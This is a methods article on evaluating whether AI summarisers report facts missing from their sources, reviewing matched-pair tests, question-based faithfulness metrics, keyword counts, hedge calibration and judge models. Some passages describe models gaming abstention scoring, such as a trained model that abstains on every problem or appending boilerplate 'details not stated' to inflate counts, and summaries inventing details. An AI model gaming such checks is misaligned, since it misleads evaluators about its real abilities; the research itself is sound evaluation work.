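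The weakness of this test is that a model can produce different summaries of the same source on different runs, so a name may disappear by chance. The tester therefore needs several summaries of each version of the source. If the name appears in nine of ten summaries of the complete source and in none of ten summaries of the incomplete one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

### A form with a field for the fact

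The last option is to have the model fill in a form instead of writing free text. For the treaty, the fields might be the year, the protected species and the name. The tester gives the model the form with each source and reads the name field, which will contain a name, a statement such as "not stated", or nothing.

An empty field is ambiguous unless the instructions define it. *The Critical Role of Aspects in Measuring Document Similarity* (2026) includes a prompt that avoids this ambiguity by having the model first record whether the document discusses a given aspect, "Yes" or "No", and summarise that aspect only if the answer is "Yes". An empty summary next to a "No" then means the model has reported that the document does not discuss the aspect.

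Clinical notes are forms in everyday use, and models differ greatly in how they handle sections the source doesn't cover. *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) compares notes by a leading general model with notes by a small model trained on existing examples. The general model wrote placeholders such as "Past Medical History: Not documented" 3.44 times per note on average, and the small model never did. In one pair of notes for the same visit, both received a perfect score for factual accuracy, so that score evidently doesn't measure whether a note flags missing information.

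The small model may have omitted "Not documented" because of the format it learned in training. All 250 of its notes used the section headings from its training examples, although the prompt asked for different ones. If those examples seldom contained "Not documented", the model would have been unlikely to write it, even if it could detect that the information was missing.

A form is easy to score, but its empty fields prompt the model to look for specific information. A model that fills in the name field correctly might still not mention in a free summary that the name is missing. An empty field may also lead the model to enter a name the source doesn't give.

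### Outcomes and rates

All of these tests have the same possible outcomes. Let N₁ be the number of answerable items, whose sources contain the fact, and N₀ the number of unanswerable ones.

| Source | Outcome | What the summary does with the treaty's name | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Correct | Gives the name in the passage | C = correct / N₁ |
| Complete | Wrong | Gives another name | W = wrong / N₁ |
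| Complete | Silent | Gives no name and no comment | S₁ = silent / N₁ |
| Complete | False report of absence | States that the passage doesn't name the treaty | F = false reports / N₁ |
| Incomplete | Silent | Gives no name and no comment | S₀ = silent / N₀ |
| Incomplete | Explicit abstention | States that the passage doesn't name the treaty | E = explicit abstentions / N₀ |
| Incomplete | Unsupported answer | Gives any name, including the real one | U = unsupported answers / N₀ |

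The four rates for complete sources add up to 1, as do the three for incomplete sources. The total abstention rate on incomplete sources is S₀ + E, or 1 − U. Reporting S₀ and E separately is better, because a model can reach a high total just by writing very short summaries.

On complete sources, F measures a clear error, while S₁ does so only if the brief asked for the name.

It is also worth recording whether a silent summary mentions the treaty at all. Lin and colleagues use a three-level scale for hospital records: a summary can state a sentence's content directly, reflect it indirectly or leave it out. On a similar scale, a summary that mentions "a 1937 treaty" would rank above one that covers only birds and eagles.

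### What the pair adds

When a summary omits a fact, the omission alone doesn't show whether the source lacked the fact or the summariser dropped it. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) reports an audit of notes that a language model had drafted from 3,000 recorded primary-care visits. Another language model assigned a cause to each fact missing from the drafts. Only 14.9% of the missing facts were in the transcript but dropped by the drafting model. The auditor attributed another 33% to "chart context", and a person reading only the notes couldn't have told these from the dropped facts.

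A matched pair shows what the model does when it is given the fact. Here are invented results from a test of 100 pairs.

| Summary of the complete source | Silent on the incomplete source | Explicit abstention | Unsupported answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 43 | 5 | 12 | 60 |
| Silent | 34 | 0 | 1 | 35 |
| Wrong, or false report of absence | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 80 | 5 | 15 | 100 |

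Across all pairs, U is 15%. But in 35 of them the model left the fact out even when the source contained it, so there was little chance that it would invent a replacement. The more useful figure covers only pairs in which it included the fact correctly:

U among included facts is the share of pairs correct on the complete source that are unsupported on the incomplete one. Of the 60 pairs correct on the complete source, 12 are unsupported on the incomplete one, so U is 20%.

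The 43 silences in the top row are informative for the same reason. The model included the fact when the source contained it, so it had room for the fact and ranked it as important enough, but it left the fact out when the source didn't contain it. If the treaty pair is among them, the summary of the complete source names the whaling agreement and the summary of the incomplete one just refers to "a 1937 treaty". The 34 silences in the second row are almost uninformative, since the model would probably have left the fact out even if the source had contained it.

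Even an informative silence shows only that the model didn't fill the gap, not that it recognised it. A program that copies sentences would give the name from one source and omit it from the other without detecting anything. Only explicit abstention is evidence that the model identified the missing fact, and only if F is low, because a model that attached "name not given" to everything would score well on E.

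### What question-based faithfulness measures can detect

Researchers used reader models to check summaries before large language models became the usual tool. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) traces the idea to a 1999 evaluation based on the principle that a good summary should answer a reader's key questions about an article. In later studies, one person wrote the questions and another answered them from the summary. FEQA automated this process and reversed it, taking questions from the summary and looking for the answers in the source.

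The program selects a name or noun phrase in the summary and generates a question that the phrase answers. A reader model then answers the question from the source, and the program compares its answer with the phrase. Suppose a summary calls the treaty the Bald Eagle Protection Act. The generated question might be "What was the 1937 treaty called?", which the incomplete source doesn't answer. FEQA can use a reader model that was trained on SQuAD 2.0 and can return "unanswerable". It counts that response as a sign of an unfaithful summary.

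QAGS, which Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) introduced in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, works in much the same way. In one of their examples, a rugby report says that Ryan Hall "was sent to the sin-bin for the first time in his career", but the summary says he was sent to "Leeds Rhino" for the first time. Asked who was sent to Leeds Rhino, the reader model answers "Ryan Hall" from the summary but finds no answer in the report.

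Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, measured how much this ability to return no answer contributes. Their program gives a score of zero to any question that the source doesn't answer, and discards badly formed questions that even the summary doesn't answer. On a benchmark of faithful and unfaithful summaries, with both kinds weighted equally, the program reached an accuracy of 77.5% with both rules, 72.1% without the zero-score rule, and 67.4% without either.

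The treaty example shows why the rule helps. A reader model that must always give an answer might well choose "Bald Eagle Protection Act", which the passage mentions right after the treaty. That answer would match the false summary exactly, so the program would mark the error as correct.

Durmus and colleagues examined 100 questions and found that the reader model behaved correctly on 78% of them. In most of its errors, it answered an unanswerable question or failed to answer an answerable one. Fabbri and colleagues give an example of the second kind, in which a summary correctly said that "the band" would perform two shows. The reader returned "unanswerable", although the article made clear that the band was Twisted Sister.

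These measures can catch invented details that no tester anticipated. *LEMON* (2026), a paper on monitoring models for errors, describes a summary of an article about an airport ramp agent. The article gave only the hours of his shift, but the summary added that he had been working overtime, that he was reportedly exhausted and that an airline was investigating him. One prepared question would miss most of these additions, but questions generated from the summary could cover them all.

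But questions generated from a summary can't reveal a gap that the summary doesn't mention. Aperstein and colleagues describe a text by its answerable question set, meaning all the questions it can answer. Questions generated from a summary belong to the summary's set, so if the source doesn't answer one of them, the summary contains something unsupported. If the summary never names the treaty, though, the program has no phrase from which to generate a question about the name.

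Generating questions from the source as well doesn't solve this. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, use both directions. Their recall score, which measures how much important content a summary retains, is

recall = Σ W(q) × (1 − P(no answer | summary, q)) / Σ W(q),

where the sums run over questions q generated from the source, and W(q) is the estimated importance of each question. This detects the omission of a fact that the source contains. The treaty's real name is in neither text, so a question about it is in neither set. Someone has to supply that question from outside, which is what an unanswerable item does.

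The recall formula also doesn't measure whether the summary's answer is right. Scialom and colleagues chose it so that "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics" would both get credit, and they acknowledge that it misses false answers. With the complete source, a summary that misnamed the treaty could therefore score as high on recall as one that named it correctly. The error would have to show up in the precision score, which compares the answers themselves.

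Explicit abstention may even lower a summary's score. If a summary mentions "a 1937 treaty that the passage does not name", a program could generate the question "What does the passage not name?" The passage doesn't state what it leaves unnamed, so a literal reader model would return "unanswerable", and QAFactEval would score this accurate remark as zero.

An "unanswerable" result also doesn't always identify the faulty part of a summary. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* that generated questions often repeat the summary's errors. From the false treaty summary, a program might ask which animals the 1937 treaty called the Bald Eagle Protection Act protected. The source can't answer that, so the program would flag "whales", even though "whales" is correct. In one set of unfaithful news summaries,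 93.1% of QAFactEval's questions contained material that the article didn't support. Simply checking whether the summary's words occurred in the article located errors better than the question-based method. Having people write the questions didn't solve the problem.

Researchers have since turned to large language models for these checks. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) reports correlations of 0.33 to 0.53 between QAFactEval and human ratings. For each set of ratings, at least one newer evaluator based on entailment or a language model did better. *QFS-Composer* (2026) still uses the older measures QAGS and QuestEval to assess summaries written for a query.

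Researchers also continue to use question-based checking with stronger models. Nguyen and colleagues report agreement of up to 0.738 (1 is perfect) with human ratings of coverage. They also pass unanswered questions back to the summariser so it can revise. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) also draws its questions from the texts it compares. Better models should reduce the reader's errors, but they don't change where the questions come from.

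### Other explanations for the results

A summariser may detect a gap in the source but leave it unmentioned because of a length limit. In the treaty example, "called the International Agreement for the Regulation of Whaling" takes nine words and "that the passage does not name" takes six, so a summary with room for the name also has room to say it is missing. But reporting that a short fact is missing, such as a date or a dose, takes more words than stating it would. The tester can repeat the test at several lengths to see whether the summariser abstains explicitly when it has more room.

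Salience, or how much a fact matters to the summary, is harder to control. Scialom and colleagues trained their importance estimate on what human summaries of news articles contained, and Lin and colleagues similarly relied on past clinical summaries. People may still disagree about particular cases. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) gives a synthetic example in which a clinical note counts as acceptable despite omitting the doctor's decision to continue the same medication, on the grounds that no clinician would understand the visit differently.

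Restricting the analysis to facts that appeared in the summary of the complete source removes most of this problem. However, adding a formal name can make a treaty seem more important, so the model may leave the treaty out of its summary when the name is removed. The tester could compensate by giving the treaty equal prominence in both versions, for example by adding a sentence on its effects.

Many prompts tell the model to output only the summary. This can rule out explicit abstention, because a model that follows the instruction may treat a remark about the source as forbidden comment. An E of zero would then reflect the prompt. Testers can measure how much the wording matters by running each pair with a neutral instruction, one that forbids comment and one that invites the model to report missing information. The neutral instruction probably gives the best indication of what ordinary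 users get.

Training can have a similar effect without any instruction. XSum, a dataset widely used to train summarisers at the time, used the first sentence of each BBC article as the summary and the rest as the source. Wang and colleagues noticed that the first sentence often contained facts, such as people's first names, that the rest of the article lacked. A model trained on such pairs learns to supply details that its source doesn't contain. Durmus and colleagues found that models trained on XSum invented information more often than models trained on another news dataset, which more often contradicted the source.

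A model that learned the treaty's name in training may give it whichever source it receives, so training affects both halves of a pair. In a comparable case, the judge model in *LEMON* correctly flagged an accurate explanation of DNA replication as unsupported because the passage didn't contain it.

To check whether a model read the treaty's name or remembered it, the tester can put an invented name in the complete source, such as the "Bergen Whale Accord". A summary that uses this name must have taken it from the passage. If a summary of the incomplete source gives the real name, that suggests the model remembered it, while "Bald Eagle Protection Act" suggests the model borrowed a name from elsewhere in the text. But the complete source now contains a falsehood, which a well-informed model might correct or query. An invented treaty in an invented country would avoid this conflict, though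 the passage would then be less like the documents people ask models to summarise.

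## Counting words such as "unknown" and where it fails

To calculate the rates E, S₀ and U, a tester has to decide how the missing fact is handled in each summary. Reading thousands of summaries is slow and expensive, so many testers use a program to search them for lexical markers, which are words or phrases such as "unknown" or "not stated", and count every summary that contains one as an abstention.

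### Fixed labels, phrase lists and hedges

The strictest version tells the model exactly what to write when it abstains. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave maths problems with faults, such as a deleted condition, to five reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The prompt asked for the final answer in a box, made with a mathematical typesetting command. A model that thought the problem lacked information or was unsolvable had to put "I don't know." in the box and then explain why, so a program can find abstentions by checking only the box. On one set of unanswerable problems, the models abstained 17% to 54% of the time.

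In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to prefer correct answers to abstentions, and abstentions to wrong answers. In their sample outputs on maths problems, the trained model writes that it isn't confident of solving the problem and ends with "I don't know".

If a model can word its answer freely, the tester needs a list of phrases to search for. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces UnknownBench, a benchmark of questions about things that don't exist, such as invented animals and medicines, and questions with false premises. It also includes answerable questions as controls. A program searches the answers for keywords that indicate abstention, apology or denial. By this count, the best model, GPT-4, refused 65.1% of the unanswerable questions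 and 12.1% of the answerable ones.

Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych (2024), in *Attribute or Abstain*, used a phrase list to detect abstentions in answers to questions about long documents. They started from an earlier study's list and added phrases after reading model outputs. If a response contains any listed phrase, their program discards the evidence the model cited and replaces the response with "unanswerable". It compares these labels with the annotators' labels.

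A hedge list contains words that express doubt, such as "possibly", "I think" or "it is likely that". They are easy to confuse with an abstention, but they don't report a gap in the source.

### The case for counting words

A phrase search costs almost nothing and gives the same result every time, and anyone can inspect the phrase list and rerun the search. Liu and colleagues chose keyword matching for UnknownBench because it was cheap and efficient on large datasets. They put up to about 15,000 questions to each of a dozen models, so reading every response would have been a lot of work. A judge model could read the responses instead, but it costs more and its decisions may change when its provider updates it.

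A fixed label can also be unambiguous. If a form's field for the treaty's name accepts only a name or "NOT STATED", then "NOT STATED" can only be an abstention. BBQ's "unknown" option works in much the same way.

A set phrase makes abstentions easy to recognise, which matters even more in training because the program has to classify a very large number of attempts. Arora and colleagues trained their language models on maths for 1,000 to 1,500 steps, with several attempts at each problem in every step. Each attempt had to count as a success, an abstention or an error.

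The label can still be wrong, so the tester needs the complete source to check whether the model writes "NOT STATED" when the passage gives the name.

### One short source and nine summaries

Free text is much harder to sort. Here is an invented news item:

"Fire destroyed a furniture warehouse on Mill Road on Monday. Investigators said the cause was unknown. The fire also damaged Unknown Pleasures, a record shop next door. The owner had bought the warehouse for £2 million in 2019."

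The question is how much the damage cost. The item doesn't settle it, though £2 million is a plausible answer. The program searches for "unknown", "not stated" and "does not say", in upper or lower case.

| Summary | Marker found? | What the summary does about the cost | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A fire of unknown cause did £2 million of damage to a warehouse." | Yes | Unsupported answer | The source itself calls the cause unknown |
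| "A fire did £2 million of damage to a warehouse and also damaged Unknown Pleasures, a record shop." | Yes | Unsupported answer | The word is part of a name |
| "The cost of the warehouse fire is no longer unknown: it was £2 million." | Yes | Unsupported answer | The word is negated |
| "The article does not say who reported the fire, which did £2 million of damage." | Yes | Unsupported answer | The phrase concerns another fact |
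| "The article does not say what the damage cost, but it came to about £2 million." | Yes | Unsupported answer | A guess follows the caveat |
| "The article gives no figure for the fire damage." | No | Explicit abstention | Paraphrase |
| "L'article ne précise pas le coût des dégâts." | No | Explicit abstention | Another language |
| "Fire destroyed a warehouse that its owner had bought for £2 million." | No | Silent omission | The summary states only what is known |
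| "Fire destroyed a warehouse and damaged a record shop." | No | Silent omission | No words to match |

If the tester treats every summary without a marker as an unsupported answer, the program gets all nine wrong. It does better if the tester wants only the explicit abstention rate, E, since the last two summaries don't abstain explicitly. But the tester still has to sort the remaining summaries into silent omissions and unsupported answers, and a search for "unknown" can't distinguish between them.

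### False positives and attempts to remove them

A programmer could fix some of these errors. A case-sensitive search would skip "Unknown Pleasures", though it would also miss a genuine "Unknown" at the start of a sentence or in a form. Negation is harder to handle because phrases such as "not stated" and "does not say" also contain it. The program would have to accept "not stated" but reject "not unknown", and it would need separate rules for "no longer unknown" and "hardly unknown".

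A more serious problem for summaries is that the source may itself express uncertainty. A faithful summary of the fire should probably say that investigators don't know the cause, but the program would count this repetition as an abstention. One fix is to ignore any marker that also occurs in the source. But if the source calls only the cause unknown, a summary that says "the cause and the cost are both unknown" is abstaining on the cost, and the fix would discard that abstention.

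Repeating the test on the complete source exposes some of these errors. If the item gave the cost of the damage, a good summary could still say that the cause was unknown, and the program would wrongly count this as saying that the cost was missing. Subtracting the rate on complete sources from the rate on incomplete ones corrects for these errors, provided they are equally common in both.

UnknownBench's results suggest that the background rate of keyword matches can be substantial. The base version of Llama-2 13B, which was not trained to follow instructions, was counted as refusing 7.1% of unanswerable questions and 6.7% of answerable ones. Either it declined at almost the same rate whether or not a question was answerable, or the keywords appeared in its text for other reasons. The difference of 0.4 points suggests that the model had almost no ability to abstain when it should, although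 the 7.1% alone would look like a weak ability.

Subtraction doesn't help with a caveat followed by a guess, because such a sentence is likely mainly when the fact is missing. The caveat in the fifth summary is accurate and concerns the right fact, so even a program that linked phrases to facts would accept it, although the reader still comes away with a guessed cost of £2 million.

Using a keyword list made for chatbots also risks counting ordinary news content as abstention. Words of apology and denial are sensible signs of refusal in a reply to a question, but a news summary needs them to report that a minister apologised or a company denied something.

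### Abstentions that the list misses

Adding phrases to the list catches more paraphrases, but there are many ways to say that a source lacks something. "The article gives no figure", "the sum has yet to appear" and "readers will not find the cost here" have no distinctive word in common. Broader entries such as "no" or "not" would catch more of them, but would also match a large share of sentences that do not report missing information.

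If the summaries are in several languages, each language needs its own list of words to count. That is manageable for a few languages, but some lists may miss more abstentions than others. A model could then appear to abstain less in French than in English because the French list is shorter.

Lee, Gunasekara and colleagues (2024) encountered the paraphrase problem in dialogues about documents in *Multi-Document Grounded Multi-Turn Synthetic Dialog Generation*. Two of the benchmarks they used, QuAC and OR-QuAC, have a set phrase as the reference answer to unanswerable questions, such as "I do not have the information", but the models' replies varied much more. One model was asked how much Deloitte Touche Tohmatsu had given to Fossella's campaign in 2006 and 2008. It answered that the firm was the second-largest contributor in the 2006 cycle and among the largest in 2008, but that "the document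 does not provide specific amounts for these contributions".

This reply is good because it reports what the document says and identifies what is missing. But the usual word-overlap score, which ignores "the" and "a", gives it only about 0.05 out of 1, because "not" is the only counted word it shares with the reference phrase. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such mismatches may hide the benefits of their training data on unanswerable questions. They left a proper evaluation of those questions to later work and drew their main conclusions from answerable ones.

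The reply would have been even harder to classify without its last sentence. The statement that the firm is the second-largest contributor is correct, but it gives no amount and contains no marker such as "unknown". It would not answer a user who asked for an amount, but it could be the right sentence in a general summary.

### Why a summary is harder than an answer

An answer to a question usually concerns one fact, so a word such as "unknown" anywhere in it probably refers to that fact. This is less likely in a summary, which is usually much longer. The reference answers in the *Attribute or Abstain* benchmark average 3 words for its version of Natural Questions and 12 words for QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers. Its summaries of US government reports average 517 words and 20 sentences.

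Buchmann and colleagues scored abstention only on the question-answering datasets, which was sensible because their rule replaces the whole response with "unanswerable" if it contains a listed phrase. The same rule could discard a 20-sentence summary of a government report because one sentence says the report gives no budget for a programme.

Length also multiplies stray matches. Suppose that each sentence has a 2% chance of containing a listed phrase for some unrelated reason, and that sentences are independent. The chance of at least one stray match in a text of n sentences is

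1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which is 2% for a one-sentence answer and 33% for a 20-sentence summary. The same list that works well on short answers could therefore mark a third of the summaries as abstentions even if none of them mentioned the gap.

A source may also leave out several details, and a summary may handle each one differently. Suppose a clinical transcript mentions metformin without its dose, start date or prescriber, and the summary reads "Metformin 500 mg, start date not documented". The summary flags the missing date, omits the prescriber and includes an invented dose. A count for the whole summary records one abstention and misses the invented dose, which is the most dangerous of the three.

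Counting every marker such as "unknown", rather than the summaries that contain one, still doesn't show whether a model abstains where it should. A model that fills its clinical notes with "Not documented" would get a high count whether or not the visits had covered those subjects. A model could also raise its count by reporting trivial gaps, such as the source not giving the colour of a warehouse.

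The marker therefore has to be tied to the fact under test. A simple rule requires both to occur in the same sentence, such as "unknown" with "damage" or "cost". The first summary in the fire example wrongly passes, because it contains "damage" and "unknown cause". The rule also misses "The damage was severe. The article gives no figure", where the abstention comes a sentence after the fact. A grammatical parser could work out what "unknown" modifies, but it would also have to resolve references between sentences and recognise a guess that follows a caveat. That would require interpreting most of the summary, which counting words was supposed to avoid.

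### How a label spreads

Scoring by a label rewards a model for producing that label. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0 and "I don't know" scores c, which is between 0 and 1. If a model has probability p of answering correctly, its expected score is p if it answers and c if it abstains. It should therefore abstain whenever p is below c, as the designer intends.

Arora and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning with this reward often failed to produce that behaviour. With c set to 0.4, one small language model ended up abstaining on every training problem. They saw the same thing in a maze game where the player could head for the goal or for a safe square that was easy to reach. Every maze was solvable, but when the reward for the safe square was 0.4, the player soon went there every time. When the reward was 0.1, the player almost stopped going there.

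The cause lies in how this kind of training updates a model. The update depends on how outcomes differ, and it shrinks as the model puts nearly all its probability on one outcome. A model that almost always abstains seldom tries anything else, so it gets hardly any signal that some problems were solvable. Arora and colleagues replaced the expected reward with

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error)).

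The first term falls without limit as the probability of success approaches zero, which keeps pushing the model away from always abstaining. With this objective, the same small model succeeded 21% of the time and abstained 58% of the time, leaving about 21% errors.

When "I don't know" takes the place of an answer, a model that overuses it answers fewer questions correctly. A summary, however, can include such a phrase without leaving anything else out. For example, a model could end every summary with "Some details are not stated in the source." This sentence is almost always true, and it adds only eight words, so it displaces no facts unless space is very tight. Counting phrases from a list would credit the model with an abstention on every incomplete source, even when the summary invents a missing detail such as the cost of damage.

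Training a summariser on a count of words such as "unknown" would probably produce boilerplate saying that some details are unknown. Running the count on complete sources would expose the habit, but the boilerplate wouldn't exactly be false, because some detail is always missing. The scoring rule therefore has to require the summary to name the missing fact.

Liu and colleagues give some evidence that a model can output "I don't know" without having detected that a problem is unanswerable. They note that a model might produce such a simple phrase at random, so they also checked its explanation of why the problem was unanswerable. They then tested a method that monitors a reasoning model's internal signals and encourages it to abstain when these suggest that it has detected a fault in the problem.

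| Model | Abstained, unmodified | Correct reason, unmodified | Abstained, with the method | Correct reason, with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 14.4% | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 19.4% | 73.9% | 61.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 33.5% | 74.3% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 41.9% | 75.3% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 48.2% | 78.2% | 69.0% |

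If both percentages refer to all the unanswerable problems, the share that models labelled correctly exceeded the share they explained correctly by 2 to 6 points before the intervention and by 8 to 12 points after it. The method clearly helped, since correct explanations rose too. But for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, correct labels rose by 53 points and correct explanations by only 42, so about a fifth of the apparent gain was abstention without a correct explanation.

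### Checks against more careful labels

Evidence on how well keyword counts match careful reading is mixed. Liu and colleagues report that keyword matching was close to human judgment in their human evaluation for UnknownBench. This is plausible for that benchmark because each response deals with one question and the model has no source text from which to copy the word "unknown". A summarisation model does have a source text it could copy the word from, and its summary deals with more than one question.

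Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, describe in more detail what a keyword detector gets wrong. They study questions with no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540°, and add a signal to a model's internal activations to make it more or less likely to recognise that the question has no valid answer. To detect when the output switches between answering and abstaining, they originally searched for words such as "cannot", "undefined" and "no solution".

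An initial audit of 4,500 outputs found only four false positives among the 751 outputs in which this detector had reported a change, a rate of 0.5%. However, a language model helped assign the labels, and Du reviewed only the uncertain cases. The audit also had no category for abstentions that the detector missed, so it measured false positives but not false negatives.

Du and Hu later relabelled outputs under a stricter and more detailed rubric, again with help from a language model. Under this rubric, statements such as "raises TypeError" counted as recognition that a line of code has no valid result. For Mistral-7B on unmodified code questions, the number of abstentions rose from 14 to 27, so the keyword list had missed about half of the abstentions counted under the new rubric.

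The rubric also rejected outputs that gave a concrete answer and then added a caveat, such as "The result is 20. However, indexing out of range raises IndexError." The keyword detector had counted these as abstentions. They were the main reason in nine of the ten cases where the measured effect of pushing a model towards abstention shrank. The initial audit had presumably accepted many such outputs as abstentions too, which would explain its low error rate.

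Another cause was the repetitive nonsense that a model can produce when its activations are pushed strongly, which sometimes contains words from the list. In one condition, where 66% of the outputs were nonsense of this kind, the measured effect fell from 34 percentage points to 4 under the new rubric. Of 24 measured effects in both directions, 17 shrank, five grew, one stayed the same and one could no longer be measured.

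Careful labelling also produced errors. A second review of Mistral-7B's code outputs overturned 10 of 37 provisional labels because they had given credit for answers that included a caveat. After this correction, the effect was 35.4 points, the same as the keyword detector's original figure. A crude count can therefore give the right average when its errors cancel out, but a tester can't know that they have without the better labels.

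Du and Hu's results on SQuAD 2.0 are the most relevant to summaries, because those questions come with a passage. An earlier positive result rested partly on stray words, because the old detector matched fragments such as "no", "not" and "unknown" in long continuations of the passages. Under the new rubric, the four unmodified models produced 0, 1, 2 and 4 clear abstentions on the unanswerable questions, too few to measure reliably.

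The choice of which words to count can matter even more than these errors suggest. Across eight combinations of model and subject in maths and code, 184 of 386 outputs acknowledged that the question had no valid answer, but hardly any used standard refusal language such as "I cannot answer". A list of refusal phrases would have put the abstention rate near zero, while the broader rubric puts it at 48%. Questions that break a rule of mathematics invite words like "undefined", so these figures won't transfer directly to questions that a source leaves open. But a list of refusal phrases could easily miss a summary that says "the article gives no figure".

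### Do hedges track a model's confidence?

A hedge list would be more useful if each hedge reliably indicated a particular level of confidence. A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still use it consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets for this consistency. They prompted the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain.

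They estimate the model's confidence in a sentence by asking it the same question K more times:

confidence(s) = 1 − (number of new responses that contradict s) / K.

The confidence level of a hedge is the average of this value over all sentences containing the hedge. If "I think" has a level of 0.7 on one set of questions, it should have about the same level on the next set.

The confidence level calculated for a hedge from one set of questions differed from the model's confidence in new sentences from the same dataset by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, depending on the model. When the new sentences came from a different dataset, the difference rose for every model, to between 0.12 and 0.29. Different hedges also had similar levels, so a model's "perhaps" and "probably" often indicated nearly the same confidence.

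The order of the hedges seemed more stable, but much of that stability came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. For 11 of the 13 models, the rank correlation between datasets was at least 0.68, where 1 means that the order stays the same. However, Liu and Cohan had included sentences without a hedge as a category. When they removed it, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it stayed at about 0.78 for the small Qwen3-1.7B.

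This leaves some use for simply counting the sentences that contain a hedge, at least within one task, but it gives little support to a scale that treats "possibly" as a stronger abstention than "probably". Liu and Cohan used a language model to extract the hedges, and on 300 hand-checked samples it found every one, with 97% precision, so finding them wasn't the difficulty.

Even if hedging words tracked confidence perfectly, counting them would not measure abstention. In the fire example, a model that always gives the cost as £2 million has a confidence of 1 because its responses never contradict one another, and so does a model that always writes "the article gives no figure". The confidence measure can't distinguish the unsupported answer from the correct abstention because it compares the model's responses with one another and not with the source.

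Ordinary summaries may also contain few hedges to count. In the UnknownBench study, Liu and colleagues found that models rarely hedged without an explicit instruction to, except when they refused outright. Those models date from 2023, and current ones may differ.

### When a lexical marker is defensible

Counting a word or phrase is a reasonable way to measure abstention when the output has a field for the fact under test and the instructions define one label for a missing value. The scoring program should accept only that label or an answer in the required format, and report everything else as invalid. "NOT STATED, probably £2 million" would then be invalid instead of passing as an abstention. The tester also has to run the model on the complete source, which includes the fact, to catch cases where the model uses the label even though the source gives the answer.

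In free text, a phrase list can help a tester find examples to read, for instance by picking out 200 likely abstentions from 10,000 summaries. The tester should also read a random sample of the unmarked summaries to find abstentions that use wording not on the list.

A tester who wants to report a rate from a phrase list needs to measure its errors by hand first. Let s be the share of true explicit abstentions that the list catches, and f the share of other summaries that it wrongly marks. If the true rate is E, the list will mark

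M = sE + f(1 − E)

of the summaries, so E = (M − f) / (s − f). Suppose the list catches 60% of explicit abstentions, wrongly marks 5% of other summaries and marks 20% overall. The true rate is then about 27%.

The correction is only as accurate as the values used for s and f, which depend on how a particular model words its summaries. A new model may write "the article gives no figure" where the old one wrote "not stated", which would lower s and make the new model appear to abstain less. The hand check therefore has to cover each model, language and prompt in the comparison. If s is close to f, the list barely distinguishes abstentions from other summaries, and correction cannot make the estimate reliable.

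## Judging abstention by meaning and scoring both halves of a pair

A phrase list matches words rather than meaning, so it misses abstentions such as "the article gives no figure". A judge model, which reads the output and classifies it as abstaining or not, can recognise that sentence. But its verdict depends on how its prompt defines abstention, and a single verdict on a whole summary can be wrong in the same ways as a word count.

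### What a judge model receives and returns

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge because models abstain in many ways. In its example, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. A model could abstain by saying it doesn't know, asking for the weight, or explaining that the dose depends on the weight.

Their prompt first defines an abstention as a response that expresses a lack of knowledge or high uncertainty, or points out a problem with the question. It then describes what counts as abstention for seven kinds of question, such as those with a false premise or missing context. After that, it gives the question, the reference answers, the benchmark's label for whether the model should abstain, and the model's response. The judge, a small model (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct), replies "Yes" or "No".

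To validate the judge, the researchers collected 300 responses from two models. They independently labelled each one as a full abstention, a partial abstention or neither, then discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. They used half of the responses to refine the judge and half to test it. The judge matched the consensus on 88% of the about 150 test responses. With a sample of that size, the true figure could plausibly be between 82% and 92%.

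Two larger judges reached almost the same overall agreement but made different mistakes.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Share of its "Yes" verdicts that were right | Share of abstentions it caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 86% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 96% | 77% |

For every 100 abstentions that people identified, the small judge would count about 97 and GPT-4o about 80. A tester who switched from the small judge to GPT-4o would see measured abstention rates fall by about a sixth, even if the models under test had not changed.

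Including the benchmark's label in the judge's prompt is risky. Kirichenko and colleagues tell the judge to rely mostly on the question and the reference answers, but it could still use the label as a hint. If the judge counted vague responses as abstentions on unanswerable items and as answers on answerable ones, models would seem better at telling the two apart than they are. Rerunning the judge without the label would show how much this matters.

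Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, adapted the prompt for models with a search tool. Their three judges agreed with one another on abstention 92.3% of the time on average. A person who labelled 100 responses agreed with the main judge, GPT-4o-mini, on only 84 of them, so the judges probably share some mistakes.

Raw agreement also depends on how common abstentions are. If 84% of responses abstained, a judge that always replied "Yes" would reach 84% too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

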